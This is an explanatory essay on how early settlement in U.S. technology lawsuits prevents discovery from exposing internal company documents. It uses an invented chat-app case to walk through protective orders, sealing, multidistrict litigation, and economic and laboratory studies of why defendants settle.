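# Early settlement and the disclosure of internal documents in technology lawsuits

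## How a lawsuit brings company documents out, and where settlement stops it

An early settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement before the defendant has handed over a substantial number of internal documents. In the United States this also matters to people outside the case, because a civil suit is one of the few ways a private person can force a company to open its files. The company must do so during discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side gives the other relevant documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If it settles before discovery, it does not have to hand over those documents.

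Technology companies hold many internal documents that outsiders would like to read, such as test results, incident reports and engineers' messages about a product's risks. Some of what the public knows about social media companies' research on young users comes from lawsuits that went far enough to bring such documents out. More recently, people have begun to sue the makers of AI chatbots. A company can hand over documents in a lawsuit without the public ever seeing them, and a case may settle before the company hands them over, after it does but before they become public, or after they are published.

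### From complaint to trial

A suit begins when the plaintiff, the party claiming a wrong, files a complaint. The complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for money or for an order requiring the defendant to do or stop doing something. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the complaint and almost all related filings are open to the public through PACER, an online records service. But the plaintiff has to write the complaint from personal experience, press reports and occasionally a leak, because at this point nobody outside the company has read its internal documents unless someone has leaked them.

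The defendant generally has 21 days to answer. It can first file a motion to dismiss, arguing, for example, that the court has no authority over the case or that the complaint describes no legal wrong. The judge rules mainly on the complaint as written, so the motion doesn't bring out internal documents, and some judges postpone discovery until they have decided it. Like a settlement, a dismissal can end a suit before discovery, as can a contract clause that sends the dispute to private arbitration.

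If the suit survives, the judge sets a schedule for discovery. According to *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan 2012), a guide for federal judges, a party may presumptively obtain everything material in its opponent's control, "so long as the requesting party knows how to ask for it." A lawyer who has never heard of a particular memo must therefore write a request broad enough to cover it. The company's lawyers then search its files, hold back privileged material such as legal advice, and give the rest to the other side, a step called document production. Lawyers also take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath while a court reporter makes a transcript. No judge is in the room, and journalists have no right to be there. The opposing lawyers, the experts they hire and often the plaintiff are now the first outsiders to read the company's internal documents.

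After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide some or all of the case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The company typically argues that the evidence cannot support the claim. The plaintiff responds with the most damaging documents the company handed over, attached as exhibits. Anyone can read these exhibits unless the judge seals them, which keeps them out of the public record.

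Claims that survive summary judgment can go to trial, where the lawyers show their exhibits to a jury in open court. Reagan (2010) writes in *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* that the public has a qualified right of access to evidence admitted at trial, and in high-profile cases courts often post the exhibits on their websites.

Very few suits reach trial. Of the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 30, 2025, only 1,462, or about 0.4 percent, ended during trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. Half of those had lasted more than 30.7 months. The wait depends heavily on the court. *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026) reports a 2025 median of 16.4 months in southern Florida, the fastest federal district.

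### Why production is not publication

Endo (2020) recounts in *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* that the federal rules originally required parties to file deposition transcripts and written answers from discovery with the court. A 1980 amendment let judges excuse parties from filing, and a 2000 amendment reversed the default, so parties now keep most discovery to themselves until they use it in the case or a judge orders them to file it. According to a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, a lawyer who uses discovery material may file only the excerpts "directly germane" to the matter at hand.

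The public has no right to demand the documents that parties exchange in discovery. The leading case is *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. The leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation. The newspapers asked in discovery for the group's finances and the names of its donors, and said they meant to publish what they learned. The trial judge ordered the group to hand over much of this information but barred the newspapers from using it for anything except the lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the bar, reasoning that the newspapers had the information only because a court had compelled the group to disclose it. Such an order cannot stop a party from publishing the same information if it came from another source, an exception that matters for whistleblowers.

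The obstacle in that case was a protective order, a court order that limits who may see or use what the parties produce. Without one, a plaintiff who receives a company's memo is presumptively free to give it to a reporter. To get one, a company must in principle show good cause, meaning that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury. Embarrassment alone is rarely enough for a business. In practice, Reagan explains, judges in document-heavy cases sign blanket orders. The producing side then marks its own documents confidential in good faith, and the judge examines a marking only if somebody challenges it. Some orders add a stricter tier, "attorneys' eyes only," which keeps a document even from the opposing party itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for parties to adopt.

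Endo examined how federal judges handled 100 protective orders that the parties had jointly proposed, all from January 2018. The judges approved 83 unchanged, modified 12 and refused 5, though they later approved revised versions of those five. On average, the order came 113 days after the suit began. All but one of the orders first approved required the parties to return or destroy the confidential material when the case ended, and 85 expressly stayed in force afterward. Endo does not offer the set as a statistical sample, and the set leaves out cases in which nobody asked for an order or the parties fought over one. Still, it shows that a company meets little resistance when the other side agrees to secrecy. Nobody intervened in any of the 100 cases to contest a confidentiality marking between January and August 2019.

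A produced document usually becomes public only when a lawyer uses it in court. The public has a right of access to documents attached to a motion that could decide the case, such as one for summary judgment, but that right is much weaker for documents attached to filings in a discovery dispute. Companies can ask the judge to seal what the lawyers file, but they face a harder test than the one for a protective order. A case-law study on the U.S. Courts website reports that judges often require compelling reasons.

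The suits accusing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing their platforms to addict young users have made public some of the documents the companies handed over in discovery. At a summary judgment hearing in Los Angeles on October 28, 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the plaintiffs' lawyers display internal documents that had never been shown in open court, including TikTok papers describing a "slot machine effect." Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that the companies' lawyers objected repeatedly because Kuhl had not yet ruled fully on their request to seal.

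The share of internal documents that plaintiffs file in court can be very small. Bloomberg Law's *'Massive Legal Siege' Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) describes millions of pages of internal documents across the state and federal suits. In the federal suits, the plaintiffs planned to file 17,000 pages of exhibits to oppose summary judgment. *Social Media MDL Judge Warns Attys Against Flooding Docket* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the judge threatened sanctions if they filled the record with irrelevant documents. If "millions" means at least two million, the planned exhibits are less than one percent of the total.

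### Suits brought in groups

Product suits against large companies often come in batches, and courts can handle them together in several ways. In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and a judge must approve any settlement that binds the group.

In multidistrict litigation (MDL), each plaintiff keeps a separate suit, but a panel of judges sends federal suits with common facts to a single judge for pre-trial work. Under the U.S. Code, suits unresolved after that work return to their original courts. One aim, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2019), is to avoid duplicate discovery, so a company can produce its documents once for thousands of plaintiffs. MDLs now include more than half of all pending federal civil cases, according to HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025).

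California's state courts have their own version, the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). The social media suits are in both a federal MDL in Oakland and a JCCP before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles. Judges in either system may hold bellwether trials, which try one or a few cases and are meant to show what the others are worth.

### Two kinds of settlement

Parties can settle at any time, even while a jury is deliberating, and judges encourage them to. Whether a company's internal documents are disclosed depends more on when the case settles than on how much the company pays, but newspapers tend to report every settlement the same way, as a company paying to avoid a trial.

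An early settlement comes before the company has handed over many documents and stops the handover, so the other side never learns what the files contained. An eve-of-trial settlement comes after the handover, shortly before or during the trial. By then the opposing lawyers have read the documents and have probably filed some of them, so the settlement can prevent only further publication. Law360 listed Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states over social media addiction in a September 2026 roundup. That settlement came about ten months after the Los Angeles hearing, so it could not make the documents shown there secret again.

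Many settlements come after the company has produced documents but well before trial. The plaintiff's lawyers already have the documents when they negotiate, as they would in a late settlement, but the public learns about as much as it would from an early one.

In an invented case, a safety engineer at a company with a popular chat app writes a three-page memo warning that a planned feature keeps some teenagers up most of the night, and sends it to six colleagues. The company launches the feature anyway. A year later a family sues, and the judge eventually sets the trial for month 35.

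If the case settles at month 4, the motion to dismiss is still pending and the company has produced nothing. The engineer and the six colleagues have read the memo, and the company's lawyers very likely have too, because they needed to know how bad the case was before they made an offer. The family accepts without learning that the memo exists. Outsiders can look up the complaint and see that the case is over, but they may not be able to tell why. The U.S. Courts' guidance for journalists is inconsistent on this point. One page warns that the fact of a settlement is often not on the public record, while another says it is usually apparent.

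If the case settles in month 20, the family's lawyers have already found the memo, which the company marked confidential and produced in month 12 among 200,000 other pages. They have shown it to an expert witness and questioned the engineer about it at a deposition. The parents may have read it too, unless it was for attorneys' eyes only. The judge has not read it, because nobody has filed it with the court. The memo almost certainly raised the settlement amount. If the protective order is like most of those Endo examined, the family and its lawyers must now return or destroy their copies. The order also still forbids them to describe what they read. A judge can modify such an order so that a plaintiff in a similar suit gets the same papers, as Reagan notes, but that plaintiff has to know the papers exist. Once the copies are gone, the plaintiff has to start again by requesting the papers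 from the company.

In month 27 the family's lawyers attached the memo to their brief opposing summary judgment. The company asked the judge to seal it, and in month 30 the judge refused. Anyone with a PACER account can now read the memo, and several newspapers have quoted it. The settlement in month 34, four weeks before trial, leaves the memo public. But the public loses the engineer's testimony in open court, the verdict, and the contents of the 200,000 pages that neither side had reason to file. If the judge had granted the request to seal, or the parties had settled while it was pending, the memo's only new readers since month 20 might have been the judge and the court's staff.

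The result in month 4 also depends on the family having sued alone. If theirs were one of 800 suits in a multidistrict litigation (MDL), settling with them would leave 799 plaintiffs with the same request for documents, and the company would have to settle with nearly all of them to keep the memo private.

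## Models and laboratory tests of why defendants settle early

Two parties can settle a lawsuit when the least the plaintiff will take is below the most the defendant will pay. Most economic models of settlement start from that condition. They differ in what each side knows, who makes the offer, and whether anyone outside the case is watching.

### The settlement range

Suppose the family in the chat-app case has a 40 percent chance of winning $5 million, and each side would spend $0.5 million on taking the case to a verdict. On average, the family can expect to win $2 million at trial and keep $1.5 million after legal costs, so it should accept anything above $1.5 million. The company can expect to lose the same $2 million and spend $0.5 million on its own lawyers, so it should be willing to pay up to $2.5 million. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both sides better off than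 a trial would. The range is $1 million wide, which equals the two sides' combined legal costs.

This works only if they roughly agree about the odds. If the family puts its chance at 55 percent and the company puts it at 30, the family wants at least $2.25 million, the company will pay at most $2 million, and there is nothing to agree on. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give the general rule, which dates from the early 1970s. If negotiating costs nothing, the case goes to trial when

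P_p − P_d > C / J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the combined cost of a trial and J is the damages. Here C / J is one fifth, so the family can be up to 20 percentage points more hopeful than the company believes it should be before the range disappears. Klerman and Lee add that a range doesn't guarantee a settlement. Each side may hold out for most of the $1 million and end up in court anyway.

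So far the company stands to lose what the family stands to win, but a company worried about its documents has more at stake. Suppose a trial would make the engineer's memo and similar papers public, leading to claims by other people, called follow-on suits, that would cost the company another $6 million on average. The most it should pay to avoid the trial rises from $2.5 million to $8.5 million. The family's minimum is still $1.5 million, so the settlement range is now $7 million wide. The extra $6 million does not depend on how badly the family was hurt.

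The $8.5 million figure is too high because it assumes that paying the family prevents every later claim. Other users can read the complaint, or hear that the company paid, and decide to sue, so the company has to subtract the expected cost of those claims. If an open settlement left a 60 percent chance of the $6 million loss, the company would subtract $3.6 million and pay at most $4.9 million. If a confidential settlement left a 10 percent chance, it would subtract $0.6 million and pay at most $7.9 million. The $3 million difference is the most it should pay for confidentiality alone. These percentages are invented, and in a real case nobody knows them with much precision.

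### What the plaintiff doesn't know

The calculation above assumed that both sides had the same estimate of the odds. In month 4 of the chat-app case, their estimates almost certainly differed, because the company's lawyers had read the memo and the family had never heard of it. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) showed how such a gap in information can prevent a settlement even though a trial would cost both sides money.

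In Bebchuk's model, the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, but the plaintiff knows only how that chance varies across similar cases. The plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Economists call this screening because the demand separates defendants who would rather pay from those who would rather go to trial.

For example, the family's 40 percent chance of winning at trial could be the weighted average of two possibilities. There is a 40 percent chance that the company's files are damaging, in which case the family would win 70 percent of the time. Otherwise the files are harmless and the family would win 20 percent of the time. With damages of $5 million and costs of $0.5 million a side, a company with damaging files should pay up to $4 million to settle, and a company with harmless files up to $1.5 million.

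The family has two sensible demands, $1.5 million and $4 million. Either kind of company accepts the lower demand, but only one with damaging files accepts the higher. The family takes the other kind to trial, where the family nets $0.5 million on average. The higher demand is worth 0.4 × $4 million plus 0.6 × $0.5 million, or $1.9 million. This is more than the certain $1.5 million, so the family asks for $4 million, and negotiation fails in 60 percent of cases.

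*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) describes the general result as a cutoff. When the defendant has the private information, every case where the plaintiff's chance of winning is below some threshold goes to trial, and every case above it settles. In the example, the family is more willing to gamble on the high demand when damages are larger, and less willing when trial costs are higher.

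Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published a different model in 1986, in which the party with the private information makes the offer. This is called signalling, because the offer may reveal some of that information. Their informed party was a plaintiff who knew the size of the damages, but the logic also works for a company that knows what its files contain. A company with harmless files would like to offer $0.5 million, the least the family should take from it. If the family always accepted, a company with damaging files would make the same offer and save a lot of money. The family must therefore reject low offers often enough that a company with damaging files gains nothing by making one.

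In this example, "often enough" means that the family rejects a $0.5 million offer five times in seven. An honest company with damaging files would offer $3 million, which is what the family could expect to net from a trial against it. If that company bluffs by offering $0.5 million, the family accepts two times in seven, and otherwise the company faces a trial that costs it $4 million on average. Bluffing therefore also costs $3 million on average, so the company gains nothing by it. But a company whose files are harmless makes the same $0.5 million offer, and it too goes to trial five times in seven. In Reinganum and Wilde's version, the chance of a trial rises steadily with the strength of the informed party's case, with no sharp cutoff.

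Both models explain why a company might want to settle before discovery and why it might fail to. In the screening model, if the family sees only a 20 percent chance of damaging files, the high demand is worth $1.2 million on average. That is less than the certain $1.5 million, so the family asks for $1.5 million and every company pays. A company with damaging files would have paid $4 million, but it settles for $1.5 million because the family doesn't know what the files contain. If the family puts the chance of damaging files above about 29 percent, it demands $4 million instead, and a company with harmless files refuses.

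Discovery can then make a settlement possible. Once the family has read the files, it can ask for $4 million or $1.5 million, depending on what they show, and either company should accept. The parties will have spent some of the money that settling earlier would have saved, so the range of settlements both would accept is narrower, but the disagreement that blocked the deal is gone. This is a good reason to expect many settlements between document production and trial, even if everyone behaves rationally.

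Which companies settle, and when, matters a great deal to the public. In the screening example, the company with damaging files settles early at either level of suspicion, and the only company that ever lets the family read its files is the one with little damaging material in them. I don't expect real cases to divide so neatly. A company with a bad memo may refuse an early demand to look like a company without one, or because it hopes the family's lawyers will never ask for the folder that contains it. Klerman and colleagues also call the assumption that one side knows everything "extreme and unrealistic." In an employment suit, for example, the fired worker may know more about how a supervisor treated her, while the employer knows more about how her work compared with that of her colleagues. The assumption is closer to the truth in a suit over a product's design than in many other disputes,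 because most of the information the plaintiff lacks is in the company's files.

### What a plaintiff can charge for silence

In the Bebchuk model, nobody outside the case matters. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) adds another possible victim. The paper begins with a suit against Xerox, whose plant near Webster, New York, had leaked a hazardous chemical into the groundwater. The company told local residents about the leak and assured them it posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued over illnesses that included a rare cancer in a teenage girl. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them, without admitting liability. The judge sealed all the court records and barred the families and their lawyers from discussing the case with the press or the public.

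In the model, one person sues and another person may have suffered harm from the same company without realizing it. Unlike the plaintiff, the company knows how much it is to blame in the present case and whether the other victim exists. If the case goes to trial, the other victim is certain to learn of the company's involvement and will sue. An open settlement makes that less likely, and a confidential settlement makes it less likely still. The plaintiff names one price for an open settlement and another for a confidential one, and the company accepts one of them or goes to trial.

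In the earlier example, a later suit would cost the company $6 million, and the other victim learns enough to sue 60 percent of the time after an open settlement and 10 percent after a confidential one. With these numbers in the model, the plaintiff's best pair of demands is $4 million for an open settlement and $6.9 million for a confidential one. The table gives the company's total expected cost, including later suits, in millions of dollars. In the model, the company chooses the option the plaintiff prefers when two options cost the same.

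| What the company knows | Trial | Open, at $4m | Confidential, at $6.9m | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging files, another victim | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.5 | Confidential settlement |
| Damaging files, no other victim | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.9 | Open settlement |
| Harmless files, another victim | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.5 | Confidential settlement |
| Harmless files, no other victim | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.9 | Trial |

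The third row is surprising because the company would probably win the present case but still pays $6.9 million to avoid a trial that would alert another potential plaintiff. In this model, the company's fault in the present case is separate from its fault in the later one. For example, Xerox's chemical might have contributed little to one resident's illness and a lot to another's.

Daughety and Reinganum trace the extra money a plaintiff gets for a confidential settlement to three sources. First, confidentiality can prevent some trials, which saves legal costs. Second, setting one price for a confidential settlement and another for an open one helps the plaintiff tell companies apart and charge each one more. Third, a later victim may never find out whom to sue, and so may lose a claim without knowing it.

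How much each source contributes depends on the case. In one example, the plaintiff thinks there is an even chance that another victim exists. If a rule forbade confidential settlements, the plaintiff's best demand would be a single open price of $3.9 million, and only the company in the last row of the table would go to trial, as before. The plaintiff would expect about $2.9 million under the rule, compared with $4.4 million without it. Nearly all of that $1.5 million difference comes from the company's saving on the later victim's suit. The other $20,000 or so comes from the company with damaging files and no other victim, which gains nothing by paying $4 million instead of $3.9 million.

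In the full model, the first plaintiff always gains from the option of confidentiality and the later one always loses. Settlement usually becomes more common, though there are exceptions. The company can be worse off, as in the example. The average plaintiff can be better off, in the sense that many people would accept the risk of being the second victim for a chance of being the first. Daughety and Reinganum call their findings suggestive rather than definitive. Their model leaves out dangers that continue after the settlement, which is a large omission if the product is still on sale. They also let the plaintiff set the price. A family that doesn't know other victims exist can't charge for keeping quiet about them, so the company may get its confidentiality clause for very little.

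The prospect of follow-on suits also changes the screening problem, making early settlement much easier. Suppose the family knows that other victims exist, so that any trial would cost the company the extra $6 million whatever its files contain. The family can now get $6.9 million from either kind of company, or gamble on getting $9.4 million, which only a company with damaging files would pay. The family would lose far more than before if negotiations failed, so it should gamble only if it is at least 72 percent sure that the files are damaging, compared with 29 percent when there were no other victims.

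The opposite happens if the later suits depend on what is in the files. A company with harmless files then has nothing extra to fear from a trial and will still pay only $1.5 million to settle, while a company with damaging files will pay $9.4 million. The family should risk demanding the higher amount once it sees about an 11 percent chance that the files are damaging. Discovery matters much more in this version because the family can't tell which kind of company it is facing without reading the documents. A lawsuit over an internal safety memo seems to me closer to this second version, which is a reason not to assume that companies with the most to hide can always settle early.

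### When a first case reveals something about the next

Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, modeled claims that depend on the same conduct, such as a series of crashes with one cause or a manufacturer's repeated use of poor materials. In the model, the company is equally to blame in both cases and everyone knows that a second victim exists, but that victim still has to connect the injury to the company. A second plaintiff who does can also learn from how the first case ended. A trial record shows exactly how strong the claim is, an open settlement reveals the amount, and a confidential settlement reveals only that the parties settled.

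Suppose a company expects to lose $4 million in each of two suits. If it fights the first, its expected loss is $8 million. If it settles the first confidentially, it still faces a 10 percent chance of the second suit, an expected loss of $0.4 million, so it will pay the first plaintiff up to $7.6 million. If it settles openly, the chance of a second suit is 60 percent, so it will pay up to $5.6 million. The first plaintiff in the model always chooses confidentiality.

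Daughety and Reinganum find that moderately guilty companies, as well as the guiltiest, pay this premium for confidentiality. The first plaintiff has more to lose if negotiations fail when the deal includes confidentiality, and so makes a demand that moderately guilty companies will accept. A second plaintiff who sees a confidential settlement therefore can't tell which kind of company agreed to it. As a result, first suits settle more often when confidentiality is available, and second suits, if anyone files them, go to trial more often. Total spending on trials falls. The average plaintiff is worse off and the average defendant better off, a clearer result than in the 1999 model.

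In their example, 178 residents of two trailer parks in Wrightsboro, North Carolina, sued the oil company Conoco, accusing it of letting gasoline from a nearby station leak into their drinking water. Conoco settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the terms. A clerk gave a reporter a copy by mistake, and the *Wilmington Morning Star* printed the main details on its front page. The court held the reporter and the newspaper in contempt and set the civil penalty to reflect what the story was likely to cost Conoco in other suits. The company was then defending more than fifty similar claims around the country. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds, but the penalty is a rare case of a court estimating the monetary value of a settlement's secrecy.

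These results depend on confidentiality reducing publicity. Daughety and Reinganum show that if a secret settlement attracted more attention than an open one, all their main conclusions would reverse and nobody would choose secrecy. If the two attracted equal attention, choosing between them would make no difference. Secrecy about one settlement is also worth much less in an MDL, where the other plaintiffs already know whom to blame. The first plaintiff in the model would rather bargain alone than find the second victim and join forces, because a partner would have no reason to keep quiet for the first plaintiff's benefit.

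The company may also take less care if it can later pay to keep claims quiet. In the model in *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2003), a firm that settles confidentially makes less safe products on average than a firm committed to openness, and average safety can even decline over time. Customers may respond by buying less, but only if they realize that the company settles in secret, which is harder for real customers than for those in a model.

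Hua and Spier (2005), in *Information and Externalities in Sequential Litigation*, study what future defendants can learn from a first case. A long-lived plaintiff sues over an accident and may later suffer similar accidents caused by other companies. Those companies watch the first case, revise their beliefs about the harm, and adjust their precautions. For example, a school district might sue one app maker while a dozen others wait to see how much damage a late-night notification feature does. A public verdict would help the others decide how careful to be. But the district and the first defendant bear the cost of the trial and receive only part of the benefit, so their joint incentive to produce public information is too small. Neither side in the model is hiding anything, but they will still settle cases that others would have learned from, simply to save on legal fees.

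### Why a company might refuse to pay

A company that expects to be sued again has to consider whether settling will attract more claims. Suppose someone brings a weak claim with a 5 percent chance of winning $5 million. A trial would cost the company $0.75 million on average, including its own lawyers, so taken alone the claim is worth settling for anything less. If settling at $0.5 million brings in two more people with equally weak claims who expect the same amount, the total rises to $1.5 million, and the company does better to fight. It does better still if people believe it will fight. The claimant would spend $0.5 million to win $0.25 million on average, and so has no reason to pursue the claim unless the company is likely to settle before trial. A reputation for never settling is expensive to build, but it can deter many small claims.

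That reasoning is weakest for a company with damaging documents. If the company fights a strong claim to the end, those documents may become public and attract more claims than a settlement payment would have. It risks much less disclosure by fighting a weak claim. The same company might therefore fight some suits on principle and quietly settle others, and outsiders can't easily tell which policy it is following in a given case.

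Settlement can also look like an admission. Daughety and Reinganum discuss a 1991 model by Peterson in which the trial outcome in the first case determines fault in the second. A second plaintiff who sees the company settle concludes that it is probably to blame. Settling doesn't offset this disadvantage by reducing publicity, since everyone already knows the company is involved. Peterson finds that the first suit is less likely to settle when another is coming, the reverse of the result in the 2002 model. Which model fits depends on whether later plaintiffs still need to discover that they have a claim or only need to learn how strong it is.

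Some companies may go to trial to learn how strong their legal position is. Bernhardt and Xu model a defendant who may face several plaintiffs in turn. In a later version, co-written with Lee, trials happen even though the parties make no prediction mistakes and have no private information, because what they learn from a trial may spare them pre-trial costs in later suits. For a company facing a new kind of claim, such as an injury that a user blames on a chatbot, an early ruling in its favor could be worth more than the cost of getting it.

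Negotiations can also fail for reasons other than private information. Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, argues that perfectly rational parties who know everything relevant may still fail to settle out of court. Vasserman and Yildiz model excessive optimism, where each side is too confident of winning. In their model, many settlements come very early or right at the deadline, with fewer in between, and they report that real negotiations follow the same pattern. Discovery doesn't necessarily remove this optimism, since opposing lawyers can read the same memo and each think it helps their case.

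### Laboratory tests

Court records are a poor way to choose between these explanations because they rarely include rejected offers and never show what each side privately believed. In a laboratory, researchers can control what each side knows, record every offer, and run the same dispute many times.

*Why Wait to Settle?* (Sullivan, 2016) tested whether private information delays settlement. It builds on Sullivan's doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, *An Experimental Study of Settlement Delay in Pretrial Bargaining with Asymmetric Information* (2011). A National Science Foundation grant summary (2009) appears to describe the same project. Participants negotiated a series of mock lawsuits in real time, and the design let the researchers separate the effect of information from the effects of practice and of differences between people.

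Private information increased the average time to settlement by as much as 90 percent in some versions of the experiment, and it caused delay under several bargaining arrangements. This is good evidence that a gap in knowledge can cause delay on its own, because Sullivan created the gap and could compare negotiations that had it with otherwise similar ones that didn't. The results gave less support to the game theory behind the prediction and didn't clearly confirm every part of it, so the delay may have happened for reasons other than those in the models. Sullivan suggests that private information may be only one of several causes.

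Paul Pecorino and Mark Van Boening have run several related experiments. In *An Empirical Analysis of Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (2004), they gave the private information to plaintiffs and let them share it before bargaining. When plaintiffs could share it credibly, those with strong cases had significantly fewer disputes. In another version, plaintiffs could send messages that defendants couldn't check. Defendants gave these messages some weight, but the messages did not reduce disputes for plaintiffs with strong cases.

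These roles are reversed in a typical suit against a technology company, where the defendant holds the information. Still, the finding suggests that a company with harmless files probably won't settle the case by telling the family's lawyers there is no damaging memo, because a company with such a memo would say the same thing. The company has to show them something they can check, most obviously the files.

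Pecorino and Van Boening (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Signaling and Screening Models of Litigation*, compared the two types of models by keeping the amounts and probabilities the same and changing only who made the final offer. The uninformed party made it in the screening version, as in Bebchuk's model, and the informed party made it in the signalling version. They report behavior that departs from the theory. This isn't very surprising for signalling, because the family in the earlier example would have to work out that it should reject exactly five out of seven low offers.

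*Experiments on the Effects of Cost Shifting, Court Costs, and Discovery* comes closest to testing discovery itself. Its 128 subjects bargained over injury claims for cash. The experimenters varied whether legal costs shifted between the parties, how high court costs were, and whether discovery was available. Cost shifting did not change the settlement rate. Giving both sides full information significantly increased it, as one would expect if private information had been preventing some settlements.

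Laboratory subjects are typically students playing for small sums. The foundation's entire grant was $12,000, less than one percent of the family's minimum in the chat-app example. A student who rejects a reasonable offer out of irritation loses a few dollars, while a general counsel who does so has to explain the decision to the board. Higher stakes might make people more careful or more stubborn, and we can't tell which from these experiments. Real parties also negotiate through lawyers, who have handled similar cases and may have their own reasons to settle or continue.

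The experiments are also mostly about what two bargainers know about each other. They don't recreate a company that fears a newspaper story, a regulator or several hundred further claims, so they provide much better evidence that private information delays settlement than that companies pay extra for silence. A laboratory could test the second idea by adding a third player who learns of a claim only if the first two go to trial. It would be harder to reproduce the stakes of a real case, in which the third player might have a sick child and the company might still be selling the product.

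## What the cases that go on reveal about the cases that settle

Outsiders learn about companies' internal documents mainly from suits that did not settle early. If those suits were a random sample, a reader could use them to estimate how common damaging memos are in the suits that settled. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the similar problem of how much people can learn from trial verdicts about disputes that never reach one. Most of their evidence concerns who wins and how much, but the reasoning also applies to documents.

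### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models every dispute as a point on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. In a negligence suit, the less care a company took, the further to the right its case lies. The legal standard is another point on that line, and the plaintiff wins only the cases to the right of it. If both sides knew exactly where a case lay, they would therefore have no reason to go to trial.

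In practice each side has to estimate the position, with some error. The model assumes that the two errors are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, centered on zero. Both sides know their estimates may be wrong, so they estimate their chances of winning. A plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the standard sees a 50 percent chance.

Klerman and Lee consider a defendant whose estimate of the facts is less favorable to the plaintiff than the plaintiff's own by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant sees 16 percent, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff's estimate instead falls two standard deviations short of the standard, the plaintiff sees a 2.2 percent chance and the defendant 0.1 percent. The gap is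 then only about 2 points, although the two sides disagree about the facts as much as before.

In the chat-app case, the settlement range disappeared once the family's estimate of its chance of winning was more than 20 points above the company's. The case therefore goes to trial if the gap is 34 points but can settle if it is 2. It can also settle far to the right of the standard, where both sides are nearly certain that the family would win. Priest and Klein assume that the parties settle whenever a range exists, which leaves mostly close cases for trial.

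As both parties' estimates become more accurate, the cases they still disagree about lie closer to the standard. A very narrow band around it contains about as many cases on one side as on the other, so plaintiffs should win about half of the trials, whatever the law requires. If courts made the law friendlier to plaintiffs, the parties would settle the claims that had become strong and try a new set of close ones.

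Document production should make both estimates more accurate. If the engineer's memo shows that the company ignored a clear warning, both sides will move their estimates well to the right, and the case will probably settle soon after the family's lawyers read it. If the warning was hedged, or the company acted on it, the case may stay near the standard. By this reasoning, debatable documents should appear at trial more often than disastrous ones. The models of private information instead predict that the companies with the best cases go to trial. But Klerman and colleagues found that the prediction about close cases still largely holds when each side has part of the information.

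### Which predictions survived

Priest and Klein relied on graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman (2016) gave the first full proofs 32 years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, which separated six claims in the original article and tested five of them mathematically. The claim that has held up best is that litigated disputes are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. It holds in nearly every model of litigation, and most of the evidence supports it.

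The claim that plaintiffs win half of trials has much weaker support. Lee and Klerman proved it only as a limit, which the win rate approaches as the parties' errors shrink toward zero. At the limit, every case settles and there are no trials to count. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to this limit because only about 1 percent of disputes reached trial, and they treated the other 99 percent as settlements. But judges dispose of many cases by ruling on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds. Nearly all the studies they review find win rates other than 50 percent. In *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2016), Gelbach proves that any win rate is possible, even when both sides predict outcomes very accurately.

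Priest and Klein also argued that selection is so strong that win rates reveal nothing about the law or the quality of claims. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reply that changes in the law or in the quality of claims still affect win rates, though selection makes the effect smaller. One study in their later review looked at employment discrimination suits during recessions, when fired workers have more trouble finding new jobs and may bring weaker claims. Plaintiffs' win rate fell, as expected if selection is only partial. Gelbach considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic, because researchers can rarely check the conditions under which such inferences are sound. Similarly, if more damaging documents came out of lawsuits one year than the year before, it would be hard to tell whether companies were behaving worse or settling fewer of the bad cases.

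### When one side has more to lose

The 50 percent prediction also depends on the defendant losing exactly what the plaintiff wins. A company that loses a safety trial may also lose customers or face more claims. Suppose losing to the family would cost the company $2.5 million on top of the $5 million in damages, and each side still spends $0.5 million on the trial. The table shows two close cases in which the sides' estimates are 34 points apart.

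| Family's chance of winning | Least the family accepts | Most the company pays, equal stakes | Most the company pays, extra $2.5m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family believes 50%, company believes 16% | $2.0m | $1.3m | $1.7m |
| Family believes 84%, company believes 50% | $3.7m | $3.0m | $4.25m |

If the stakes are equal, both cases go to trial. If the company faces the extra loss, it settles the case it might well lose and goes to trial in the one it expects to win. Plaintiffs should therefore win fewer than half of trials when the defendant has more at stake, and more than half when the plaintiff does.

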